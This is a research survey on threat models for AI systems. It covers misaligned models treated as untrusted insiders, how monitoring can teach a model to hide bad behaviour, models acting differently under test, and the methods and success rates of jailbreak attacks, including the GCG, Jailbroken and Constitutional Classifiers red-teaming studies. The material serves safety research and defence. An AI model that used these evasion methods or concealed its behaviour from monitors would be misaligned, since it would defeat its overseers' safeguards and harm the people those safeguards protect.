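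Shah and colleagues have two further categories with no adversary. In one, the AI makes a mistake, such as overloading a power line that it doesn't know needs repair. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work well there. The other covers harm from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, as in Critch's scenario. They say their categories can overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help steal its parameters.

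An AI can count as an adversary without being malicious. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a model that has come to believe through training that a harmful action is good.

The separation matters because a developer can trust different things in each case. The developer can train a model to refuse hostile users, which makes the model part of the defence. If the model is the adversary, the developer can't rely on its refusals or on what it reports about its own behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend treating the model as an "untrusted insider" and limiting and monitoring its access to other systems. Such a model resembles the malicious user in Anderson's 1972 study. Researchers in AI control study how to get useful work from models that may be trying to evade their overseers.

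The question of what this insider knows is familiar from work on classifiers. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* considers a model trained to satisfy a second model that judges its answers. The first model might know only roughly how the judge works (black-box knowledge), be able to query it (grey-box), or have its code and parameters (white-box). The essay's black-box attacker is therefore weaker than the usual one. The essay advises against relying on secrecy, and notes that the "adversary" may be just the training procedure. If the judge wrongly approves of certain answers, training will make the model produce more of them, even though nobody, including the model, set out to deceive the judge.

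Monitoring has a related weakness. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a model to avoid setting off its monitor, it may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The training would in effect let the attacker query the defence without limit.

The threat model must also limit the adversary's power, because a sufficiently capable AI might defeat any safeguard. DeepMind's alignment team hoped in 2023 that its methods would work early enough in training that they would never have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave superintelligence for later work. These limits resemble the limit on computing time in cryptography, except that developers keep making the adversary stronger, so a safeguard that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for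 the next.

Company frameworks have also adopted this adversary. Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down. Under the 2026 version, the company can accept a model that has reached the lower threshold for this kind of risk if the model is very unlikely to have the "propensities" needed to cause significant harm. A developer can study the one model it plans to deploy and influence what that model tends to do, whereas a bank can't protect its cash machines by establishing that most of its customers are honest.

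The evidence about propensities has to be good, however, because a model might behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Even capabilities are becoming harder to judge. Anthropic's policy requires the company to make a detailed case about misalignment once a model can automate enough AI research. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but said this was increasingly difficult to establish and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

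Ngo argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once someone misuses an AI agent by telling it to do something harmful, it behaves much as a misaligned agent would. The defences also overlap, since looking for hidden triggers planted by an attacker is nearly the same problem as looking for circumstances in which a model would turn against its developer. Ngo instead proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AI systems that tries to gain power illegitimately, regardless of who is in charge.

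This reasonably describes what someone monitoring an agent would see, but it doesn't settle which safeguards to trust beforehand. If only the users are hostile, training the model to refuse is useful, and checking users' identities will keep some of them out. Neither measure does much against a hostile model working for an honest user. Ngo's coalition, in which the developer can trust neither the user nor the model, is a useful worst case. But a developer who always planned for it would give up defences that often work.

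### Is this still a threat model?

One could object that AI safety researchers have stretched the term until it means little more than "something to worry about", and that other fields already have words for the other things it now covers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe established methods for identifying sources of risk, the events that could follow and their consequences. They warn that safety practices for the most advanced AI often depart from these methods or may even undermine them. A risk scenario could be an ordinary part of such an analysis, and calling it a threat model hides the connection. The security term also suggests a precision that few scenarios have. Critics could tell exactly what would refute Athalye and colleagues' example of a complete robustness claim, but nothing comparable would refute Cotra's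 scenario before its events were due to happen.

Threat modeling in software supports the broader use of the term. Software engineers had already stopped using an attacker as the starting point, and Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" applies to automated companies as well as to cash machines. An inexact scenario can still be useful if it leads someone to test for a failure they would otherwise have missed.

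Unlike other causes of harm, such as a worn power line, an attacker can respond to a defence. A thief who can't guess a PIN, for example, may install a camera. If an AI system can look for gaps in its monitoring, a test it passes today may be poor evidence of how it will behave tomorrow, just as a detector that stopped Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed against their second. Treating such a system as an adversary is a useful extension of the term, even if the system has nothing like human malice. The term also fits a novice or a state programme that uses a model, since both can change their plans when a safeguard stops them.

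Redwood's contractors also adapted to the defence by finding new wordings whenever the classifier improved. Their threat model was a sound way to search for failures, though it overstated how hostile the world is.

Critch's scenario fits the term "threat model" least well. Competing companies may get around a rule, but none of them is trying to cause the final disaster, and removing any one of them would not change the outcome. Critch therefore recommends working on the competitive pressures themselves, which someone looking for an attacker would probably overlook.

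## Who the attacker is in jailbreak research, 2023 to 2026

In jailbreak research, the attacker is the person using the model. For example, someone asks a chat assistant how to use a stolen credit card, the assistant refuses, and the person rewrites the request until the assistant answers. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) describes the typical defender as the company that runs the assistant or a specialist security vendor. The card's owner, who could lose money, takes no part in the conversation.

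Earlier research gave the user a different role. A spam filter works for the person who reads the mail, and an ad-blocker works for the person looking at the page. Spammers and advertisers have to get past the software without spoiling the message for that person, which limits how far they can alter it. A jailbreaker has no such reader to satisfy, so the prompt can be as long or as garbled as they like. (Prompt injection is different, because there the user is honest and a third party is the attacker.)

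*To Survive, I Must Defect* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes adversaries who use a model to acquire harmful knowledge with little effort and then break the law, which hurts society and creates risks for the provider. But it counts an attack as successful once the model has produced the prohibited content, whether or not anyone uses it to cause harm. The attack success rate therefore measures how often safeguards fail and gives little information about how much harm follows.

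### Three attackers from 2023

Three papers from the summer of 2023 connected jailbreaks with the older research on adversarial examples, and each described the attacker differently.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) mostly wanted to know how badly a model could behave in the worst case, and said they were not concerned with any particular practical adversary. Their attacker could write anything in their own messages but couldn't change the earlier conversation or the markers that separate the speakers. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced any word from a list of toxic words, a definition they admitted was extremely simple.

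The automated attacks then available succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output, when they could change up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The attacks were too weak to show whether the model was robust, because they also failed in test cases where Carlini and colleagues knew that a successful input existed. Models that accept images as well as text were easy to attack through the image, and the researchers conjectured that better text attacks would work too.

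A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented such an attack. It kept the user's request and automatically searched for text to add to it. The attacker had full access to some open models, including Vicuna, and then tried the added text on closed ones. The attack worked on 99 of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna. Success rates reached 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% against Claude.

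Zou and colleagues presented this as a continuation of research on image classifiers. They wrote that developers almost never use the best defences for image classifiers, because these defences are slow, make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs and usually stop only a narrowly defined attack. They suggested looking for alternatives to repairing models that can already produce harmful content.

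In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) assumed the attacker was an ordinary user at a chat window. This attacker can read the model's replies and try again, but can't see its parameters or training data, or change the message history or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In tests on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues' attacks worked on all 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing.

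Wei and colleagues also identified a basic difference between jailbreaks and earlier attacks. An adversarial image makes a classifier err, for example by calling a bus an ostrich, while a jailbreak draws out an ability the developer wants the model to withhold. The model's answer may be entirely correct, as when it lists tools for cutting down a stop sign, one of the milder requests in *Jailbroken*. The researchers argued that jailbreaks succeed because safety training competes with training to be helpful and covers fewer situations than the general training that gave the model its abilities.

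### Nine recent threat models

Researchers have since described many more attackers. The table below compares nine papers from 2025 and 2026, chosen to show the range. They are not a representative sample, so the table can't be used to estimate how common a feature is in the field.

Six of the nine papers propose attacks: Sun and colleagues' paper, *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), *FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026), *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) and *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2026). Two propose defences: Song and colleagues' paper and *AlcaTRAz* (2026). The ninth is a survey, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

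| Paper | Attacker's goal | Access | Query limit | Exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | An answer to a harmful question | Open models: parameters and gradients. Closed models: replies and the probabilities of the likeliest tokens | None stated | None stated |
| Sun and colleagues | Content that providers' policies prohibit | Replies only, over one or more turns | None stated | The model's internals and token scores |
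| Cheng and colleagues | An unsafe reply to a prompt that reads naturally | Replies only | None stated | Prompts too unlike the starting template |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | A reply that a judge scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm | Replies only, but the attacker can submit an invented conversation | A fixed number per request | Knowledge of the training and of the defences |
| Tan and colleagues | A reply that fulfils the harmful request | Replies only | A fixed number per request, 10 in the main tests | Token probabilities; knowledge of the model's design and training |
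| Chen and colleagues | The most harmful replies possible | Reading and changing the model's internal values as it runs | None stated | Gradients; sample answers; any system around the model |
| Song and colleagues (defence) | Harmful or prohibited content | Replies only, with full access to substitute models | None stated | Changing the model or the system prompt; knowing the defence |
| *AlcaTRAz* (defence) | A successful jailbreak | Prompts, with three levels of knowledge about the defence | Fixed set of attacks | Fine-tuning; changes to the model's internals |
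| Xu and colleagues (survey) | Violating safety policies cheaply, across many requests and models | Replies only, or full access to internals | None stated | Training data; fine-tuning; starting the model's reply for it |

Most of these descriptions of the attacker resemble those of Biggio and Papernot. Wang and colleagues describe the attacker by goal, background knowledge and capabilities, and Tan and colleagues use nearly the same headings. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts from threat modeling in software engineering, but it too describes an attacker's goals and knowledge instead of diagramming the system.

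The older template's limit on changes to the input has mostly gone. Cheng and colleagues keep something like it by requiring the text around the harmful request to stay above a set level of similarity to a starting template. But the attacker supplies that starting template and could get around the limit by choosing another one, whereas a limit on changes to an image is measured from a picture whose correct label has to stay the same. Cheng and colleagues also want prompts that people can read, partly to avoid automatic detectors. This is a sensible aim, but an attacker whose readable prompts have failed can always try an unreadable one.

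The label "black-box" can also cover quite different attackers. Wang and colleagues' attacker sees the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which help the attacker judge whether an attack is getting closer to success even when the model refuses. Sun's, Tan's and Rodríguez Béjar's attackers see only the text of the reply. Rodríguez Béjar's attacker can submit a whole invented conversation, while the one in *Jailbroken* can't alter the message history. *DoubtProbe* (2026) applies the label to a user of a complete system, who sees a reply only if the defence lets the request through.

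Papers also define full access differently. Xu and colleagues' white-box attacker can compute gradients but can't retrain the model. Chen and colleagues' attacker can change the model's internal values while it runs but can't compute gradients. Neither attacker is stronger overall, and the same is true of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers on images.

Only two of the nine set a number of queries per request in the threat model, although this number can matter more than anything else in the table. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds 40% of the time, and one with a hundred succeeds more than 99% of the time. The two budgets also count every query equally, but a provider might suspend the account of someone who keeps sending requests that the model refuses, so Debenedetti and colleagues' point about image filters applies here too.

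Assuming an attacker who is unaware of the defence strengthens the results of a paper on attacks but weakens those of a paper on defences. If Rodríguez Béjar's attacker succeeds without knowing the defence, one who knows it should do at least as well. But if Song's defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it, it may still fail against one who does. *AlcaTRAz* is more explicit, distinguishing attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who know that one exists, and those who know the exact rule it uses. It claims no robustness against attackers who know the rule, and its experiments test only unaware attackers, although according to the 2019 guide on evaluating robustness there was no reason to study them.

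### Why nobody needs an ε

In a 2026 ICML paper, Rando and colleagues explain why the limit on changes to the input disappeared. Image attacks need this limit because a large enough change to the image would also change the correct answer.

A prohibited output is prohibited whatever the input. In a slightly simplified version of Xu and colleagues' notation, a jailbreak succeeds if the attacker finds any prompt p such that

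J(M(p), r) = true,

where M is the model, r is the harmful request and J is a judge that decides whether the reply fulfils it. The judge doesn't see p, because the attacker may have disguised the request so heavily that p no longer reveals what they want. Nothing in this definition requires p to resemble r or anything else.

Without ε, researchers have no simple way to rank attackers. An image attacker limited to 8/255 is stronger than one limited to 4/255, but it isn't clear whether an attacker who may write very long prompts is stronger than one who may hold a long conversation. Researchers also lose a way to check their tests. An image attacker with no limit can always win, so if a defence seems to withstand one, the test is faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated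 attacks on language models can fail even without any limit. A failed attack could therefore mean either that the defence is good or that the search is poor.

The definition also includes trivial attacks. A user can paste harmful text into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. If the model complies, it produces output that it should never produce, but the user learns nothing. Rando and colleagues say that such a prompt reveals no meaningful new weakness, and that researchers have no agreed standard for which prompts count as attacks.

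This example suggests that harm depends partly on the input, since the same instructions may be dangerous if the model supplied them but harmless if the user did. A definition based on uplift would exclude the trick, but researchers would have to estimate what the attacker could have done without the model, which is much harder than measuring the distance between two images.

### Who decides what is harmful

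Harm has no definition as easy to check as a misclassification, which a program can detect by comparing two labels. Researchers first searched replies for particular words, as Carlini and colleagues did with toxic words, and now mostly use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues call this circular because it uses one language model to define how another should behave.

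Many automated judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even when it contains nothing harmful. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge as well as the model. Human judges aren't always better, because someone without the relevant training can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Wei and colleagues avoided that question by counting any on-topic answer as a success, without scoring its accuracy.

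A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful replies and the judge flags 80 of them. A developer then adds an output filter that works much like the judge and blocks the same 80. The judge misses the other 20, so the reported attack success rate is zero even though those 20 replies reached the attacker.

The choice of judge can change which of two attacks looks better. Tan and colleagues tested two earlier attacks against Claude Haiku 5.5. According to one judge, the first attack succeeded on 15% of requests and the second on 2%. Under another judge, which gives each reply a score, the second attack came out slightly ahead, with an average of 0.222 against 0.207. One measure is a success rate and the other an average score, but a reader who saw only one could wrongly assume that the other ranked the attacks the same way.

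Schwinn and colleagues add that companies train their models to follow different rules. Some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a security failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so those models may copy text for anyone who asks, without an attack. If a benchmark combines copyright with violence and fraud in a single score, a bad score may reflect the developer's choice of rules rather than a weakness under attack.

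### When the attacker can change the model

Most of the attackers in the table can only send prompts, but anyone who downloads an open model can also retrain it or delete parts of it. In research on image classifiers, letting attackers alter the model would have been pointless, because they could retrain it to give wrong answers. A jailbreaker who alters a model still has to get useful information out of it but, according to Rando and colleagues, doesn't need to preserve its other abilities.

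Some researchers have tried to build models that stay safe even when an attacker retrains them. They reason that no attack can extract knowledge a model doesn't have. Rando and colleagues warn that these defences are even harder to test than those for images. The tester has to search through changes to the model's parameters, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the values in an input, and has many more settings to get right. An attacker can also change both the model and the prompt, and researchers have already broken several of these defences that way.

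The recent papers differ on whether this attacker is in scope. Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to study the model's own behaviour. Song and colleagues also exclude changes to the model's parameters, but they test their defence on models deliberately retrained to be unsafe. Excluding this attacker is reasonable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and lets nobody else retrain it, but a company that publishes its model can't prevent people from retraining their copies.

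### The case for an unlimited attacker

Rando and colleagues also set out several objections to their own position, including that jailbreak researchers are at last working on the right problem. Norm limits were always a simplification, and researchers could invent similar limits for text, but most have preferred to study attackers as they are. This is a strong answer to the kind of complaint that Gilmer and colleagues made in 2018, because some users plainly will type anything to get an answer. But studying a realistic attacker doesn't by itself let researchers tell whether this year's defence is better than last year's.

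Another objection is that preventing an output may be simpler than classifying correctly. A classifier has to label every picture of guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a language model only has to avoid explaining how to build explosives, whatever the prompt. Schwinn and colleagues note that a second program can also check a language model's reply and block it if it contains something dangerous, whereas the label "guacamole" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. They report strong results from such filters, while detectors for altered images had mostly failed.

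This advantage has limits. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each seem harmless. A filter that checks one reply at a time may find nothing to block. A model can also satisfy the rule by refusing everything, so its developer has to show that it is still useful. Developers of image classifiers could do this by measuring accuracy on test images, but people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks.

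Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack and that companies reduce the risk by combining several safeguards. They argue that this progress is mostly against typical attacks, not the worst case. Complicated, secret safeguards also make it hard for outsiders to check how much protection they give.

Their recommendation resembles the distinction between security and science that the 2019 guide drew for images. Researchers who want to expose a real danger can use a vague definition of harm if the harm is clear enough in the case at hand, while those who want to advance the science should choose a smaller problem that they can state exactly. Both groups should say which they are doing.

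### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis in early 2025 and proposed what the smaller problems might look like. They argued that jailbreak research mixes the question of what a model should do with the question of whether an attacker can stop it from doing that. They wanted some researchers to study the second question with the first already settled.

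They suggested testing one narrow kind of output at a time, such as slurs, which a program can recognise far more reliably than harm in general. Researchers could compare attack methods without a judge by measuring how much each raises the probability of a chosen reply. They could also train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input, and the attacker would win by getting the key. Nobody could dispute the result, and the designers would know in advance that a winning input exists. In this respect the test resembles the cryptographers' game of identifying an encrypted message.

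Schwinn and colleagues also asked academics to concentrate on open models and shared leaderboards. Companies change their closed models without notice, so other teams may be unable to repeat an experiment. Schwinn's group doubted that researchers would break new defences for language models as regularly as they had broken those for images, because each attempt takes a lot of computing power and human effort. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested, but their team included staff from AI companies, so the worry about academics' resources may still be justified.

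Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that researchers might make progress on the simple problem while real systems stay vulnerable. They note that people have got past most leading models just by rewording requests, a weakness automated attacks had missed. Norm-bounded robustness is a discouraging precedent, since its solutions didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of change. A model that learns to guard one key might likewise be no better at refusing to help with fraud.

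The hidden key is more promising as a test of attacks than of defences. Researchers have planted adversarial examples to check attacks on image classifiers. A hidden key would similarly show whether an attack is strong enough that its failure against a company's safeguards is some evidence that the safeguards work.

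## Attempts to define a limited jailbreak attacker, 2024 to 2026

Schwinn and colleagues wanted to give the attacker a simpler goal. Other researchers kept the goal and tried to limit what the attacker may type, how much effort the attacker may use and which attacks count, as ε limits how much an attacker may change an image. Some have instead asked how much a successful jailbreak would help anyone do harm.

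### Text that looks ordinary

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, came closest to copying the image convention. Some jailbreaks are gibberish and others read like ordinary persuasion, and each paper uses a different mixture of measures to evaluate its attack. Boreiko and colleagues proposed holding all jailbreaks to one rule, under which the attacker sends a single message and every stretch of eight tokens in it must be reasonably likely to occur in real text.

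To estimate what is likely, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams, in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. The probability that token wₙ follows token wₙ₋₁ is

P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) = C(wₙ₋₁, wₙ) / C(wₙ₋₁),

where C is the number of times something occurs in the collection. They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. Eight tokens contain seven pairs, and the perplexity of the window is

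PPL = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7).

If each token had a 1 in 100 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 100. The rule allows a message only if the perplexity of every window in it is below 38,276.

Boreiko and colleagues set a generous perplexity limit, chosen so that 99.9% of windows from real text would pass. If an ordinary pair of tokens has a probability of 1 in 100 and a very strange pair has a probability of 1 in a billion, one strange pair in an eight-token window raises the perplexity from 100 to 1,000, two raise it to 10,000, and three raise it to 100,000. The limit lies between the last two values, so the attacker can use two strange pairs in any eight tokens, but not three.

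They tried five known attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests, first without the limit and then with the attacks adapted to it. The table shows the average success rates.

| Attack | What it does | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRS | Swaps tokens at random in text added to the request | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | Uses gradients to choose the added text, as Zou and colleagues did | 0.28 | 0.24 |
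| AutoDAN | Evolves a readable introduction to the request | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | Has another language model reword the request | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | Adds text that the model itself finds likely | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The filter stopped PRS and GCG almost completely before they were adapted to get past it. Testing it only with the original attacks, a mistake that Nasr and colleagues found throughout work on jailbreaks, would have made it look like an excellent defence. PRS and GCG normally produce gibberish, but even within the shared limit they did better than the attacks designed to produce readable text, a comparison that separate papers without a shared limit could not settle.

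A perplexity limit also lets attackers be ranked again, as they could with ε, because an attacker with a lower threshold can do strictly less. On 50 requests to the model Llama2-7b, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% at the usual threshold. At a stricter threshold, which only 95% of real text would pass, it struggled to exceed 25%.

However, a jailbreaker has no reason of their own to write natural text, since gibberish that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon is as useful as a polite question that does the same. The perplexity limit describes a real attacker only if the company runs a perplexity filter. The limit is then part of the defence, and the company has to accept the filter's mistakes. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests into other languages, the filter rejected 38% of the French versions, 69% of the Finnish and none of the Chinese,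 compared with 0.3% of the English originals. The filter measures how close a text is to a mostly English collection, so a French speaker can exceed the limit without attacking anything.

### Computing time

Boreiko and colleagues recorded how much computation each attack took but set no maximum. One of their comparisons suggests why a maximum would mislead. Earlier filters, which calculated perplexity with a language model instead of a table of bigrams, had seemed hard to beat. PRS beat such a filter 62% of the time, the same rate as against the bigram filter, but needed about four and a half times as much computation. A researcher who limited computation might have stopped the attack early and concluded that the language-model filter was safer. Athalye and colleagues had rejected limits on computing time for the same reason in 2018.

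Few of the recent threat models limit queries either, although a company could enforce such a limit. Instead, companies have mostly measured effort by paying people to attack a system and recording how long they spend.

### Thousands of hours of testing

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of this kind. The team, at Anthropic, wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, about which scientific content is permitted or prohibited. A language model used the rules to generate many examples of both, and the team trained two classifiers on them. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the protected model's reply as it is being written and can stop it partway.

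The attacker in this threat model is someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Sharma and colleagues argued that such a person needs detailed answers to nearly every question that comes up and can't tell when an answer is wrong. They therefore worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a field.

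They invited 405 people to attack the system, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their test questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no tester answered more than six questions, even across all their reports.

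The system the testers attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The team then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks. But the testers never attacked that version, so the 4,720 hours and the 0.38-point increase come from different systems.

Zero successes in 4,720 hours is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, this result would rule out only rates above about one per 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,600 people trying for an hour each would together find one on average.

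According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement with the same title as the paper, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons in a public demonstration in February 2025. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. Without such a grader, a real attacker would have to test the instructions by following them.

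Sharma and colleagues also set aside one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak, because a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. This was reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would have had no reason to ignore the fault. Kocher's timing attacks had similarly exploited weaknesses in how products implemented cryptographic schemes, rather than in the schemes themselves.

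### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further testing by Anthropic. Testers got past the old design by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model reply in terms that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. The new design reads each reply together with the question. To save computation, it first runs a very lightweight check on the model's internal activations and sends only suspicious exchanges to a full classifier.

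The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a high-risk flaw if, on more than five of eight questions, it drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. It counts as a universal jailbreak if it did so on all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for question and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
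| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| A check on internal values, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design, and the one flaw took 30 hours to find. The rate of wrongful refusals is far below the 44% of the first trial, and this time the refusal rate and the test results come from the same system. The evidence that the last design is also harder to break than the first one in the table is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and testers would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half the questions between the two tests.

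A count of hours should also be treated with caution because it depends heavily on who spent them. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Whether a partial jailbreak matters

The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would already reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues answer with a simple model in which the attacker has to complete a series of steps and needs help with each. Based on their most successful tester, they gave the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If only detailed answers help, the attacker completes two steps 36% of the time and ten steps 0.6% of the time.

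So Willison's objection is strong where one or two answers could do harm, as with many kinds of fraud, and weaker for a long laboratory procedure. Even for such a procedure, the calculation assumes that the attacker can't fill the gaps from a textbook or another model. Cunningham and colleagues partly addressed the objection by counting attacks that worked on six or seven of the eight questions.

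### From hours to risk

A number of hours means little without an estimate of how many hours a real attacker would spend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent and, preferably, whom they are guarding against and what they assume. Developers then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is good enough. The Institute also wants third parties to gather or check some of the evidence. Under these principles, the developer, not the Institute, is responsible for stating the attacker's limits.

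Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through an example for an imaginary company. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage done by a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The company calculates R with its guarded assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the assistant's uplift.

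In this model, safeguards work by delaying the attacker. If an attacker would need r/Q days to make r requests of an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. The company estimates E(r) from its testers' attempts to evade the safeguards.

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers, can use two a day, and has a 10% chance of success after using them all. If 100 people start and 40 would persist for the 30 days this takes, an unguarded assistant leads to four expected successes. Safeguards that add a day and a half per request lengthen the project to 120 days. If only two people would persist that long, the expected number of successes falls to 0.2. If the expected number with no assistant is 0.1, the safeguards cut the assistant's uplift from 3.9 successes to 0.1.

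Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak in ten days and it works on all 60 requests. The project then takes 40 days instead of 120, and most of the protection is gone. Once that person publishes the jailbreak, others can use it without spending the time to find one, which is the main weakness of using effort as a limit. The company that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps its testers working after release, buys jailbreaks on the black market and has a month to respond when the estimated risk rises. In one simulation with example numbers, the risk passed the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared.

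The model resembles an earlier one by Dalvi and colleagues, in which a spammer disguises a message only if the sale is worth the effort. Similarly, instead of banning its testers, the company adds to their total the time a real attacker would lose with each ban. This makes suspicious queries count against an attacker, as Debenedetti and colleagues had recommended for image filters.

Nobody has good data on f(t). Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with very uncertain inputs, many of which come from asking experts. They also say that the argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, or where the harm comes too quickly for the company to react. Still, a critic can point to the number they disagree with, which is harder to do with a report stating only that testers spent thousands of hours and found nothing.

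### One message and a fixed list of attacks

Paying hundreds of testers for every new model is expensive, and companies that use different testers and questions can't compare their results. An automated benchmark avoids both problems by using a set of attacks fixed in advance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems.

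The attacker in this benchmark can send one message and see the reply, but can't try again and knows nothing about the model's internals. The benchmark has 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. It sends each request to a system twice, once in plain words and once disguised by known jailbreak methods, and compares the share of unsafe replies. Maple and colleagues use "resilience gap" to mean the increase in that share when the requests are disguised.

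Across eight open models, unsafe replies rose on average from 11.08% to 18.65%, but the mean increase for the three smaller models was about 21 percentage points. Unsafe replies about violent crime, which the models almost always refused to discuss when asked plainly, rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Role-playing and ready-made templates worked 35.7% of the time, while most tricks that only altered the surface of the text worked less than 15% of the time.

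Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts than to plain questions. This is a hardness inversion like those Gilmer and colleagues described, because someone who knows a jailbreak can always leave it out and ask the plain question. The benchmark measures an attacker who has to use the jailbreak even when the plain question would work better.

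Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but can't yet choose between them. The model may fail to understand the disguised request, the automated judge may fail to understand a disguised reply, or the model may have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse any request written in that style. In the last case, the model would also refuse harmless requests written that way.

Averaging over attacks also understates what a persistent person could do. If each of eleven attacks worked on 18.65% of requests, independently of the others, someone who tried all eleven would succeed on about 90% of requests. Real attacks probably tend to fail on the same requests, so the true figure would be lower, but 18.65% is the success rate for a person who picks one known jailbreak, sends it once and gives up. Such people exist, and a company may well want to know how often its model resists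 them.

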